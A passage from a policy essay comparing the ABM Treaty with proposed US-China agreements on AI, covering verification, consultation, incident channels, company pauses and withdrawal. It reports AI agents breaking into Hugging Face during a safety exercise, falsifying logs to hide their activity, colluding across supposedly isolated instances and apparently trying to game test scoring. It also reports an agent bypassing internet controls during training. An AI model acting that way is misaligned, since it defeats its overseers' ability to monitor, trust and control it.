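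Congress settled much of the argument. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on the first phase of Safeguard, and Vice President Spiro Agnew cast the deciding vote. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not soon pay for more than two sites. They began to support strict limits, because a treaty that held the Soviet Union to the same number would not deprive the Pentagon of any sites it could otherwise have built. In April 1970 the United States proposed very low limits, and the Soviet Union accepted the idea in principle.

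When it later seemed that Congress might fund four sites to protect missile silos, the Pentagon reconsidered and asked for a four-to-one advantage. The Soviet negotiators insisted on equal numbers, and Nixon and Kissinger eventually accepted that they could not negotiate anything else.

The officials who wanted an advantage still gained something from the treaty. A complete ban would have been easier to verify, because any ABM test would have broken it. Laird and Packard preferred to keep a working site and test ranges, even at a greater risk of Soviet cheating, so that American engineers could keep improving the technology. The treaty gave supporters of stability immediate limits, but it also left research unrestricted and included a withdrawal clause, so those who wanted an advantage could hope to deploy something better later.

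There is much less evidence about Soviet motives. Maurer finds some reason to believe that Soviet leaders also sought a margin of nuclear superiority, but describes the record as limited and mixed. Their agreement to equal limits suggests that they preferred such limits to an unrestricted race, but it does not show that they accepted the American theory of stability.

### Whether a lead in AI would be as threatening

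The comparable argument about AI is that a large enough lead would put every other country at the leader's mercy. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state with superintelligence might find its rivals' submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence good enough to stop any retaliation. They think fully automated AI research could produce such a lead quickly. Their example is 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year.

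*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that no superpower would wait for a rival to complete a bid for AI dominance. The threatened superpower would first spy on the developers, then secretly sabotage training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply. If that failed, it might bomb them or threaten targets unrelated to AI. MAIM, the paper's scheme for deterring such bids, relies on this threat, so each side must be able to tell how far its rival has got.

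Hendrycks and colleagues cite the ABM Treaty, which kept each country's cities exposed to the other's missiles, as a model for understandings that would keep large AI projects exposed to sabotage. They treat a fortified data centre as the counterpart of a missile defence. They expect that burying a very large data centre would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Satellites could help to check a ban on fortification, although builders might disguise an excavation as a mine. But the ban would preserve only the threat of sabotage, and AI could go on improving in unprotected buildings.

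The political scientist James Fearon doubts that an AI lead could remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. In the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he points out that the weaker country would have many ways to respond. It could disconnect its nuclear command system from outside networks, use decoys, make some decisions at random, or smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's territory in advance. A disarming strike would need a huge number of things to go right the first time, without a realistic test. If Fearon is right, the leading country, like country A facing an intact force, would have a defence that could not save it.

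However, a government that wrongly expected a rival to disarm it might attack first. Karl Mueller, another contributor, stresses that stability depends on what governments believe about AI as well as on what it can do.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps rather than a sudden leap, and to arrive in some fields well before others. Scientists would still have to validate discoveries, and factories would have to make new products, so many advantages would take years to have an effect. If he is right, no single moment would allow one country to dominate the rest.

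He also considers the threat of sabotage unconvincing, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He thinks nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM would keep both sides ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger of a mistaken attack comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist even without their proposal. They think agreed warnings and inspections would reduce that danger.

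Under Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the two governments would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while the United States improved its intelligence gathering and invested enough not to fall far behind. Above all, the United States would protect its infrastructure and prepare society for AI-enabled attacks. This would include hiding, dispersing and hardening parts of its AI industry, which would make sabotage harder but would also make it harder for a treaty partner to find and count the chips.

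Mazarr's argument is stronger against the prospect of total dominance than against the prospect of a sudden lead in one military field. Progress can be uneven overall and still be fast in a field that matters to a rival. OpenAI went from its first model rated "High" for hacking to its first rated "Critical" in seven months. A sudden lead in one field could alarm a government without threatening its nuclear deterrent.

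### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the assumption, shared by many advocates of a race, that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. They argue that this is a reason not to race. Rivals would have grounds to attack the project before it was complete. Losing control of a system that could defeat any army would be disastrous for the country that built it. Even if the system remained under control, the few people who ran it could overpower their own country's institutions.

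Missile defence did not present the last two dangers. An ABM system that failed left its owner no worse off than before, apart from the cost. If both sides in an AI race take those dangers seriously, they have a motive for restraint that the superpowers lacked in 1972.

Katzke and Futerman call the resulting choice a trust dilemma. The table gives their illustrative scores for how good each outcome is for one country.

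| Its choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If its rival holds back, a country does better to hold back too, because 10 is better than 2. If its rival races, it does better to race, because 1 is better than 0. Mutual restraint and a race are therefore both stable outcomes, and the problem is to make each side confident enough that the other will hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side would do better to race whatever the other did.

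How sure a country must be that its rival will hold back depends heavily on the scores. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better if *p* is above one-ninth, or about 11 per cent. Now suppose that winning a race alone is worth 9 instead of 2, and that holding back while the rival races is worth −10 instead of 0 because it means subjugation. The country would then need to be about 92 per cent sure of its rival. If winning alone were worth more than 10, the country would face a prisoner's dilemma, and racing would be better however sure it was.

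Katzke and Futerman also give an example of why a government might build superintelligence despite the danger to humanity. In their example, the United States thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it will lose control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If American leaders consider both outcomes equally disastrous, they will build it. The example does not include inspections, but if inspections reduced the chance of China building it to below 10 per cent, holding back would be the safer choice.

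Katzke and Futerman expect inspections to work because they think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would be separate from the rest of the economy. That is hard to reconcile with how companies develop AI now, because outsiders cannot see what a data centre is computing, and OpenAI's most dangerous hacking model is also its main commercial product.

Their case also depends on a sudden, decisive advantage. That assumption makes a race most tempting, but it also gives both sides their strongest reason to avoid one. They accept that if AI improved gradually, other countries could keep up. Racing would then be less catastrophic, and each government might reasonably prefer to move a little faster than its rival.

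### Promises after power has shifted

Another possibility is to let AI development continue and promise not to abuse the result. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could easily do so. They find two main obstacles, the power shift problem and the type shift problem. The power shift problem is that a country that had become overwhelmingly powerful would have little reason to fear the penalties that now keep it to its word. The type shift problem is that the country's leaders, or their intentions, might change before it becomes that powerful.

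Spending money to demonstrate good faith does not solve this. Suppose avoiding an enemy attack is worth 10 to a peaceful government but 100 to an aggressive one, because the aggressive government expects to finish its AI and dominate everyone. The aggressive government would pay any sum the peaceful one would, so rivals could not tell from the payment which kind of government they faced.

Public promises are somewhat better because breaking them damages a country's reputation, but a dominant country might not care. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about deposits that a government would get back only if it kept its word, provided the deposits were worth more than what it would gain by breaking its word. A government could also try to build AI that could not help crush other countries or would always refuse to. Nobody yet knows how to make such refusals reliable, and a rival would also have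 to be sure that the government had no other, secret system.

The problem becomes easier when the rival is uncertain. Suppose China sees a 50 per cent chance that a decisive AI advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then achieve it, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would use it to threaten China's survival. The combined risk is 12.5 per cent. If American promises halve only the last figure, the risk falls to about 6 per cent. If China would risk war only when the danger exceeds 10 per cent, that partial reassurance would be enough to keep it from doing so.

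The ABM Treaty aimed to stop power from shifting, so it required less trust in a rival's intentions than a promise about how to use new power would have. As long as Soviet interceptors could stop only a small fraction of American warheads, the United States did not have to believe that Soviet leaders were peaceful. A verified limit on AI development would likewise require less trust than a government's promise about how it would use superintelligence.

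### Cheating and relative gain

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that China would use an agreement to overtake the United States. They expect American courts to make American companies comply, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements as precedents. They also argue that China would gain if everyone else slowed down, because it is behind in advanced models and chips.

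The objection about cheating is strongest against an agreement that leaves each government to police its own companies. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage proposes that verifiers account for nearly all of a country's or company's computing power, leaving only an acceptable amount unexplained. He accepts that this would not cover the many smaller AI systems. Violators could lose access to new chips, have existing ones switched off remotely, or face tariffs and embargoes, with military action threatened only in extreme cases. These penalties would be weaker if China could make enough advanced chips of its own.

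The Soviet Union cheated on the ABM Treaty by building a radar near Krasnoyarsk, but American satellites found it, and one radar did not amount to a nationwide defence. A successful secret AI training run could matter much more, and might be over before anyone discovered it. The danger of cheating is therefore a stronger objection to an AI agreement than it was to the ABM Treaty.

Dodge and Hochberg are also right that a complete freeze would favour the country behind, since it could catch up to the frozen level. How much the leader would sacrifice depends on what its lead is worth. If Fearon is right, the lead would not let it escape nuclear retaliation, so giving it up would weaken its security less, though companies might still lose money. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, rivals would attack the leader's AI project before it could give the leader dominance. But they also describe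 an intermediate case, in which AI gives a country a large military advantage without disrupting nuclear deterrence. The objection to restraint is strongest in this case, because the leader might be able to keep its advantage without provoking an attack.

An agreement does not have to give both sides the same limits. Maurer notes that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States ten tons of battleships for every six of Japan's. In return, the United States agreed not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which gave Japan an advantage close to home. An AI agreement could similarly give the United States a higher limit on chips in exchange for looser export controls. The precedents are mixed, because Japan later cheated on its naval commitments, and the Pentagon asked for more ABM sites than the Soviet Union but did not get them.

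Some researchers think that slowing down would be dangerous. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, thinks the main risk is a long period when neither side knows how close the other is to AI with general human-level ability. A faster and more open race might shorten that period. Brundage, by contrast, warns that competition already leads companies to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on rivals being open with each other, but a race gives them less reason to be open.

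Neither government yet seems to see a danger that would make restraint urgent. Mazarr reports that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which wide use of AI matters as much as having the best model. The dialogue the two governments agreed to in September 2026 may indicate growing concern, but it commits neither to a limit.

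### Why the United States left the treaty

Large radars and fixed launchers were as visible in 2002 as in 1972, yet the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty. Maurer explains that by the late 1990s many American supporters of missile defence thought the technology was ready for serious testing and deployment, and worried about small missile forces in hostile states such as North Korea. Bill Clinton's government tried to change the treaty to allow more American defences. When Russia refused, George W. Bush's government decided to leave.

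A defence that would do little against Russia could look useful against a much smaller force. Suppose the United States had 40 interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of success, and a hostile state fired ten single-warhead missiles. If four interceptors were fired at each warhead, and each succeeded or failed independently, the defence would have about a 92 per cent chance of stopping all ten. Against 1,000 warheads, the same 40 interceptors would stop about 28. Russia could still object that the United States might add many more interceptors later. American testing and deployment have continued since the withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, and the Golden Dome programme is meant to expand both.

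Those who valued the ABM Treaty for the stability it brought saw the American withdrawal as a betrayal. For those who had wanted an advantage, the treaty had served its purpose by holding back Soviet and Russian defences while American engineers improved their own. Each country could check that the other was complying because the hardware was visible, but this gave the United States no reason to keep complying once its leaders wanted a larger defence. Better ways to inspect data centres would likewise help countries check compliance without giving them a reason to comply.

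The compromise that won over Laird and Packard would also be harder to repeat for AI. They could accept limits on deployment partly because research would continue, and the caps on launchers and interceptors kept that research from producing a large defence. Under a ceiling on training compute, continued research would let developers build more capable models within the limit. A government that allowed this research to win its AI developers' support would therefore weaken the limit.

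## Consultation, review and withdrawal

Articles XIII to XV of the ABM Treaty set out what the parties should do when one of them suspected a violation, when the technology changed, and when one of them wanted to leave. These procedures depend much less on the nature of the weapon than the treaty's caps and bans do, so governments could copy most of the wording into an AI agreement. But the procedures were designed for governments that knew what was happening in their own programmes and had years to talk about it.

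### How the Standing Consultative Commission worked

Article XIII established the Standing Consultative Commission, and the two governments agreed on its structure in December 1972. Each government appointed a commissioner, a deputy and a small staff, and the Commission met at least twice a year. Its proceedings stayed private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. The Commission had no neutral chairman and could not give either country orders or punish it. A government that disliked an answer could ask again, use another diplomatic channel, or leave the treaty.

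The Commission dealt mainly with compliance. As the Department of State explained to Nixon, one side could raise a question based on what its satellites and radars had observed, and the other could volunteer information to clear it up. The commissioners could also discuss ambiguous activity, interference with satellites and proposed amendments, and they agreed on procedures for dismantling. The two sides used the same body for the Interim Agreement on offensive missiles.

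The Commission handled a question about the Kamchatka peninsula, on the Pacific coast, where Soviet test missiles came down. In October 1975 the Soviet Union installed a new radar there that American analysts took to be an ABM radar. Outside the deployment areas, Article IV allowed such radars only at existing test ranges or at new ones both sides had agreed on. The only Soviet range the United States had listed in 1972 was near Sary Shagan, and the Soviet delegation had avoided confirming the list.

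When the Americans raised the matter, the Soviet side replied that a range with radars had already existed on Kamchatka in May 1972, and offered to treat it as a current test range. After the Americans pressed further, the Soviet side confirmed that Kamchatka and Sary Shagan were its only two ABM test ranges and that any further range would need agreement. This gave the United States a clearer rule and let the Soviet Union keep its radar, but the two sides never settled whether installing the radar had broken the treaty.

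The Soviet Union raised questions too, complaining in 1973 that the shelters American crews put over Minuteman missile silos during construction hid the silos from satellites. The United States said the shelters protected against the weather, but in 1977 it cut their size by almost half.

Privacy made such outcomes easier because a government could change its conduct without publicly admitting fault. The Soviet Union did this when it stopped operating an air-defence radar during missile tests. But the Commission could not make a government tell the truth. Despite years of discussion, the Soviet Union did not admit until 1989 that its radar near Krasnoyarsk violated the treaty.

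### What consultation on AI would need

The commissioners represented the governments that owned the equipment, so each could find out what their own side had built. With AI, the companies have most of the facts. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which companies, universities and specialist groups know the most about advanced AI, while governments have the authority to manage a crisis.

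An incident in July 2026 shows how this could hamper consultation. According to VOA, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). If the target had been a Chinese hospital and Beijing had asked Washington about the attack that week, American officials could have denied responsibility in good faith and later been proved wrong.

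Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that both governments would first have to require large AI companies to report serious incidents to them. The governments would then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other about incidents, and would probably need some technical staff. The ABM Treaty needed no such reporting law because the armed forces already reported to their governments.

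A single threshold would be hard to choose. If it were too low, reports of minor faults would fill the channel, and if it were too high, a government might stay silent about early signs of trouble. Xiao suggests risk classification as one subject the two countries could agree on. Governments could then use graded levels instead of a single red line. In the table, the examples for levels 2 to 4 draw on suggestions from experts VOA interviewed, and the response times are only illustrative.

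| Level | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A model escapes from a test environment but reaches nothing outside the company | Discussion at the next regular meeting |
| 2 | An agent gets into a website in the other country without permission | Notice within days |
| 3 | An accidental cyber attack shuts down a hospital | Notice within hours |
| 4 | An incident affects nuclear command systems | The two leaders speak at once |

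Graded levels would let governments practise on small incidents before a large one. Raising a question would also seem less like an accusation, since a level 1 incident need not involve a breach. But each government would rate its own incidents and could rate them too low. The levels would also work better for harm that has already happened than for a model's abilities, which are much harder to measure.

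### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The two governments have so far agreed to talk about AI, but not to any rules like the Commission's. The delegations at their first official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, were badly matched. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes American technical experts facing Chinese political and foreign policy officials. The governments then held no further official dialogue on AI for more than two years, though Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume it.

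At their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which both governments announced (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In its fact sheet, the White House also promised a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, including today's models. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

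On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

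Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for relations as a whole, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. In September, Xiao had advised both governments not to impose new technology restrictions just before a dialogue. The United States released its rule on renting advanced chips abroad three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

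The most specific result was an understanding about military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first phrase covers far more than the second. According to a Chinese state media report, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that AI should always remain under human control, without limiting this to the armed forces. Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by late November neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

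At a press conference on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would also set up "joint guardrails". He gave no details or timetable, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He also said, "Whoever wins SI wins," using his abbreviation for super intelligence, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The two leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

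None of this limits any AI capability. Both countries may train any model on as many chips as they can get. The understanding on human control would restrain a military use, but no one can check compliance from outside. The incident channel most resembles the Commission's discussion of ambiguous events, where an American commissioner who asked about Kamchatka could cite Article IV. Officials who use the new channel have no treaty text to cite, so they can ask only what happened.

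Consultation can still be used for AI. Two governments can set up a body with permanent staff that meets in private, whatever they are limiting, even before they agree on any limit. To be useful, it would need domestic reporting laws and shared definitions. Triolo adds that it would last only if both sides protected the sensitive information they exchanged. The Commission's privacy rule was meant to provide that protection.

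### Outside evaluators in AI companies

The Commission could discuss only what one side had seen or the other chose to disclose. AI companies have offered some outsiders more access than either country gave the other under the ABM Treaty. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

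The investigation of the Hugging Face attack suggests what outsiders can learn. METR, a research group that tests advanced models, studied the agents' behaviour and reasoning in its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026). It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored. A foreign government that had just suffered such an attack would badly want to know this, because it bears on whether the attack was accidental or ordered, and satellites could not have revealed it.

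An embedded evaluator with enough access could also report that a model had failed a safety test, that a company was ignoring its own rules, or that a large training run had begun. An AI treaty's inspectors would need this kind of information.

A rival state could still rely on very little of this outside evaluation. The companies invite the evaluators and decide what they see, and a pledge to admit them does not by itself entitle a foreign government to any information. An evaluator at Anthropic learns nothing there about secret government projects elsewhere, and cannot show that the company has no undeclared computing. Chinese officials would have reason to doubt American evaluators chosen by an American company. If China sent its own evaluators, the company and the American government would fear espionage.

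Evaluators could be more useful in a supporting role. They could check the incident reports that a company sends its own government, which would make that government's answers through the channel more accurate. They could also test inspection methods on willing companies before two rival states had to depend on those methods. They would not be treaty inspectors unless the rival state had some say in choosing them and they had a right of access that the company could not withdraw.

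### The company pauses of 2026

Companies also restrained themselves in 2026 without a treaty. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

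In September an OpenAI agent bypassed controls on its internet access during training. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). Later that month Reuters reported that the company had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

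These pauses show that a developer can stop work quickly when its own systems alarm it. They also show that such restraint can give a rival little assurance, because each company chose what to stop and when to start again, and outsiders had to rely on its account of both.

OpenAI's Abilene site could in principle finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in just under three days. A company that had such a site and only pretended to pause could therefore complete almost five runs in two weeks without any outward sign. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but a Chinese official advising on whether China should also pause could not have ruled it out.

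Competition can also weaken a company's promise to stop. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it changed the pledge so that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A pledge with that condition gives the least protection in a close race. A verified agreement would help by letting each company know that its competitors had stopped too.

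### Amendment and review

Under Article XIV, either party could propose amendments at any time, and they took effect once both countries had ratified them. The parties also had to review the treaty together every five years, and did so in 1977, 1982, 1988 and 1993. None of these reviews led to an amendment. The only amendment that entered into force was the 1974 protocol.

Ratifying the protocol took almost 23 months, from July 1974 to May 1976, even though it only reduced the number of deployment areas. If algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year, the compute needed for a given AI capability falls about eightfold in that time. An amendment to lower a ceiling on training compute could therefore be out of date by the time it took effect.

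Five years between reviews would be far too long for the same reason. Suppose governments want the effective compute of legal models to no more than double between adjustments to the ceiling. If efficiency triples each year, they would have to meet about every seven and a half months. If it grows by a factor of 6, they would have to meet about every four and a half months, and by a factor of 16, every three months. Governments could feasibly hold regular meetings that often, since the Commission met at least twice a year, but they could not feasibly ratify changes that often.

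Governments could avoid the delay by letting a commission change some numbers. The ABM Treaty offers a modest precedent. Its commission worked out the procedures for dismantling and could consider agreed interpretations of the text, while amendments still went to both countries for ratification. An AI commission could lower a compute ceiling or revise how much each new chip counts towards a cap, within limits set by its treaty. Legislators might object to giving two appointed commissioners that much power over a large industry, and either one could block a change by refusing to agree.

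The ABM Treaty's amendment procedure would also work in an AI agreement for matters that change slowly, such as which countries belong to it. The treaty's five-yearly review would be too infrequent for AI capabilities. Review could work if a commission met every few months and could adjust limits on chips or training compute, as proxies for capabilities, without a new treaty.

### Withdrawal

Article XV gave the treaty unlimited duration but let either party leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised its supreme interests. Nobody else could overrule that decision, but the notice had to describe the events.

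On 9 May 1972, before the treaty was signed, Gerard Smith formally told the Soviet delegation on behalf of the United States that a failure to agree on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years could be a basis for withdrawal. The five years passed without such an agreement, but the United States stayed in the treaty for another quarter of a century.

Governments could invoke the withdrawal clause much more often over AI than over anti-ballistic missiles. A company outside the agreement might publish a model that matched the capability level frozen by the agreement, or a researcher might find a way to train a dangerous model with a tenth of the compute previously needed. Either could reasonably count as an extraordinary event and, on recent experience, could happen within a year or two. Governments would need to agree beforehand which events should lead to consultation before any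 withdrawal.

A notice period would also be less useful in an AI agreement than it was in the ABM Treaty. The United States announced its withdrawal in December 2001 and placed its first new long-range interceptor in a silo at Fort Greely, Alaska, in July 2004. Russia therefore had 31 months' warning before the first interceptor was in place, mostly because the system took time to develop and build. A state leaving an AI agreement could use a six-month notice period to collect data and prepare software, start a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP the day the limit lapsed, and finish within three days at a site like Abilene. Its rival would have little more than six months' warning. A state willing to cheat could finish the run before giving notice.

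A longer notice period would help only against a state that kept to it. Limits on chips would help more, because a state with only 10,000 H100-class chips when its notice expired would need another nine and a half months to complete the same run. Its rival would then have more than fifteen months in all, including the notice period. The right to withdraw can be applied to AI unchanged, but notice would give a rival similar warning only if limits on chips stayed in force until the notice expired.

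Withdrawal from an AI agreement would also reduce a rival's ability to monitor the other side more than withdrawal from the ABM Treaty did. Russia could still photograph Fort Greely from orbit after the treaty ended, because its satellites didn't need US permission. Inspectors need the host's permission to work in a data centre, and they would have to leave when the agreement ended, which is when the other side would most need to know what the chips were being used for.
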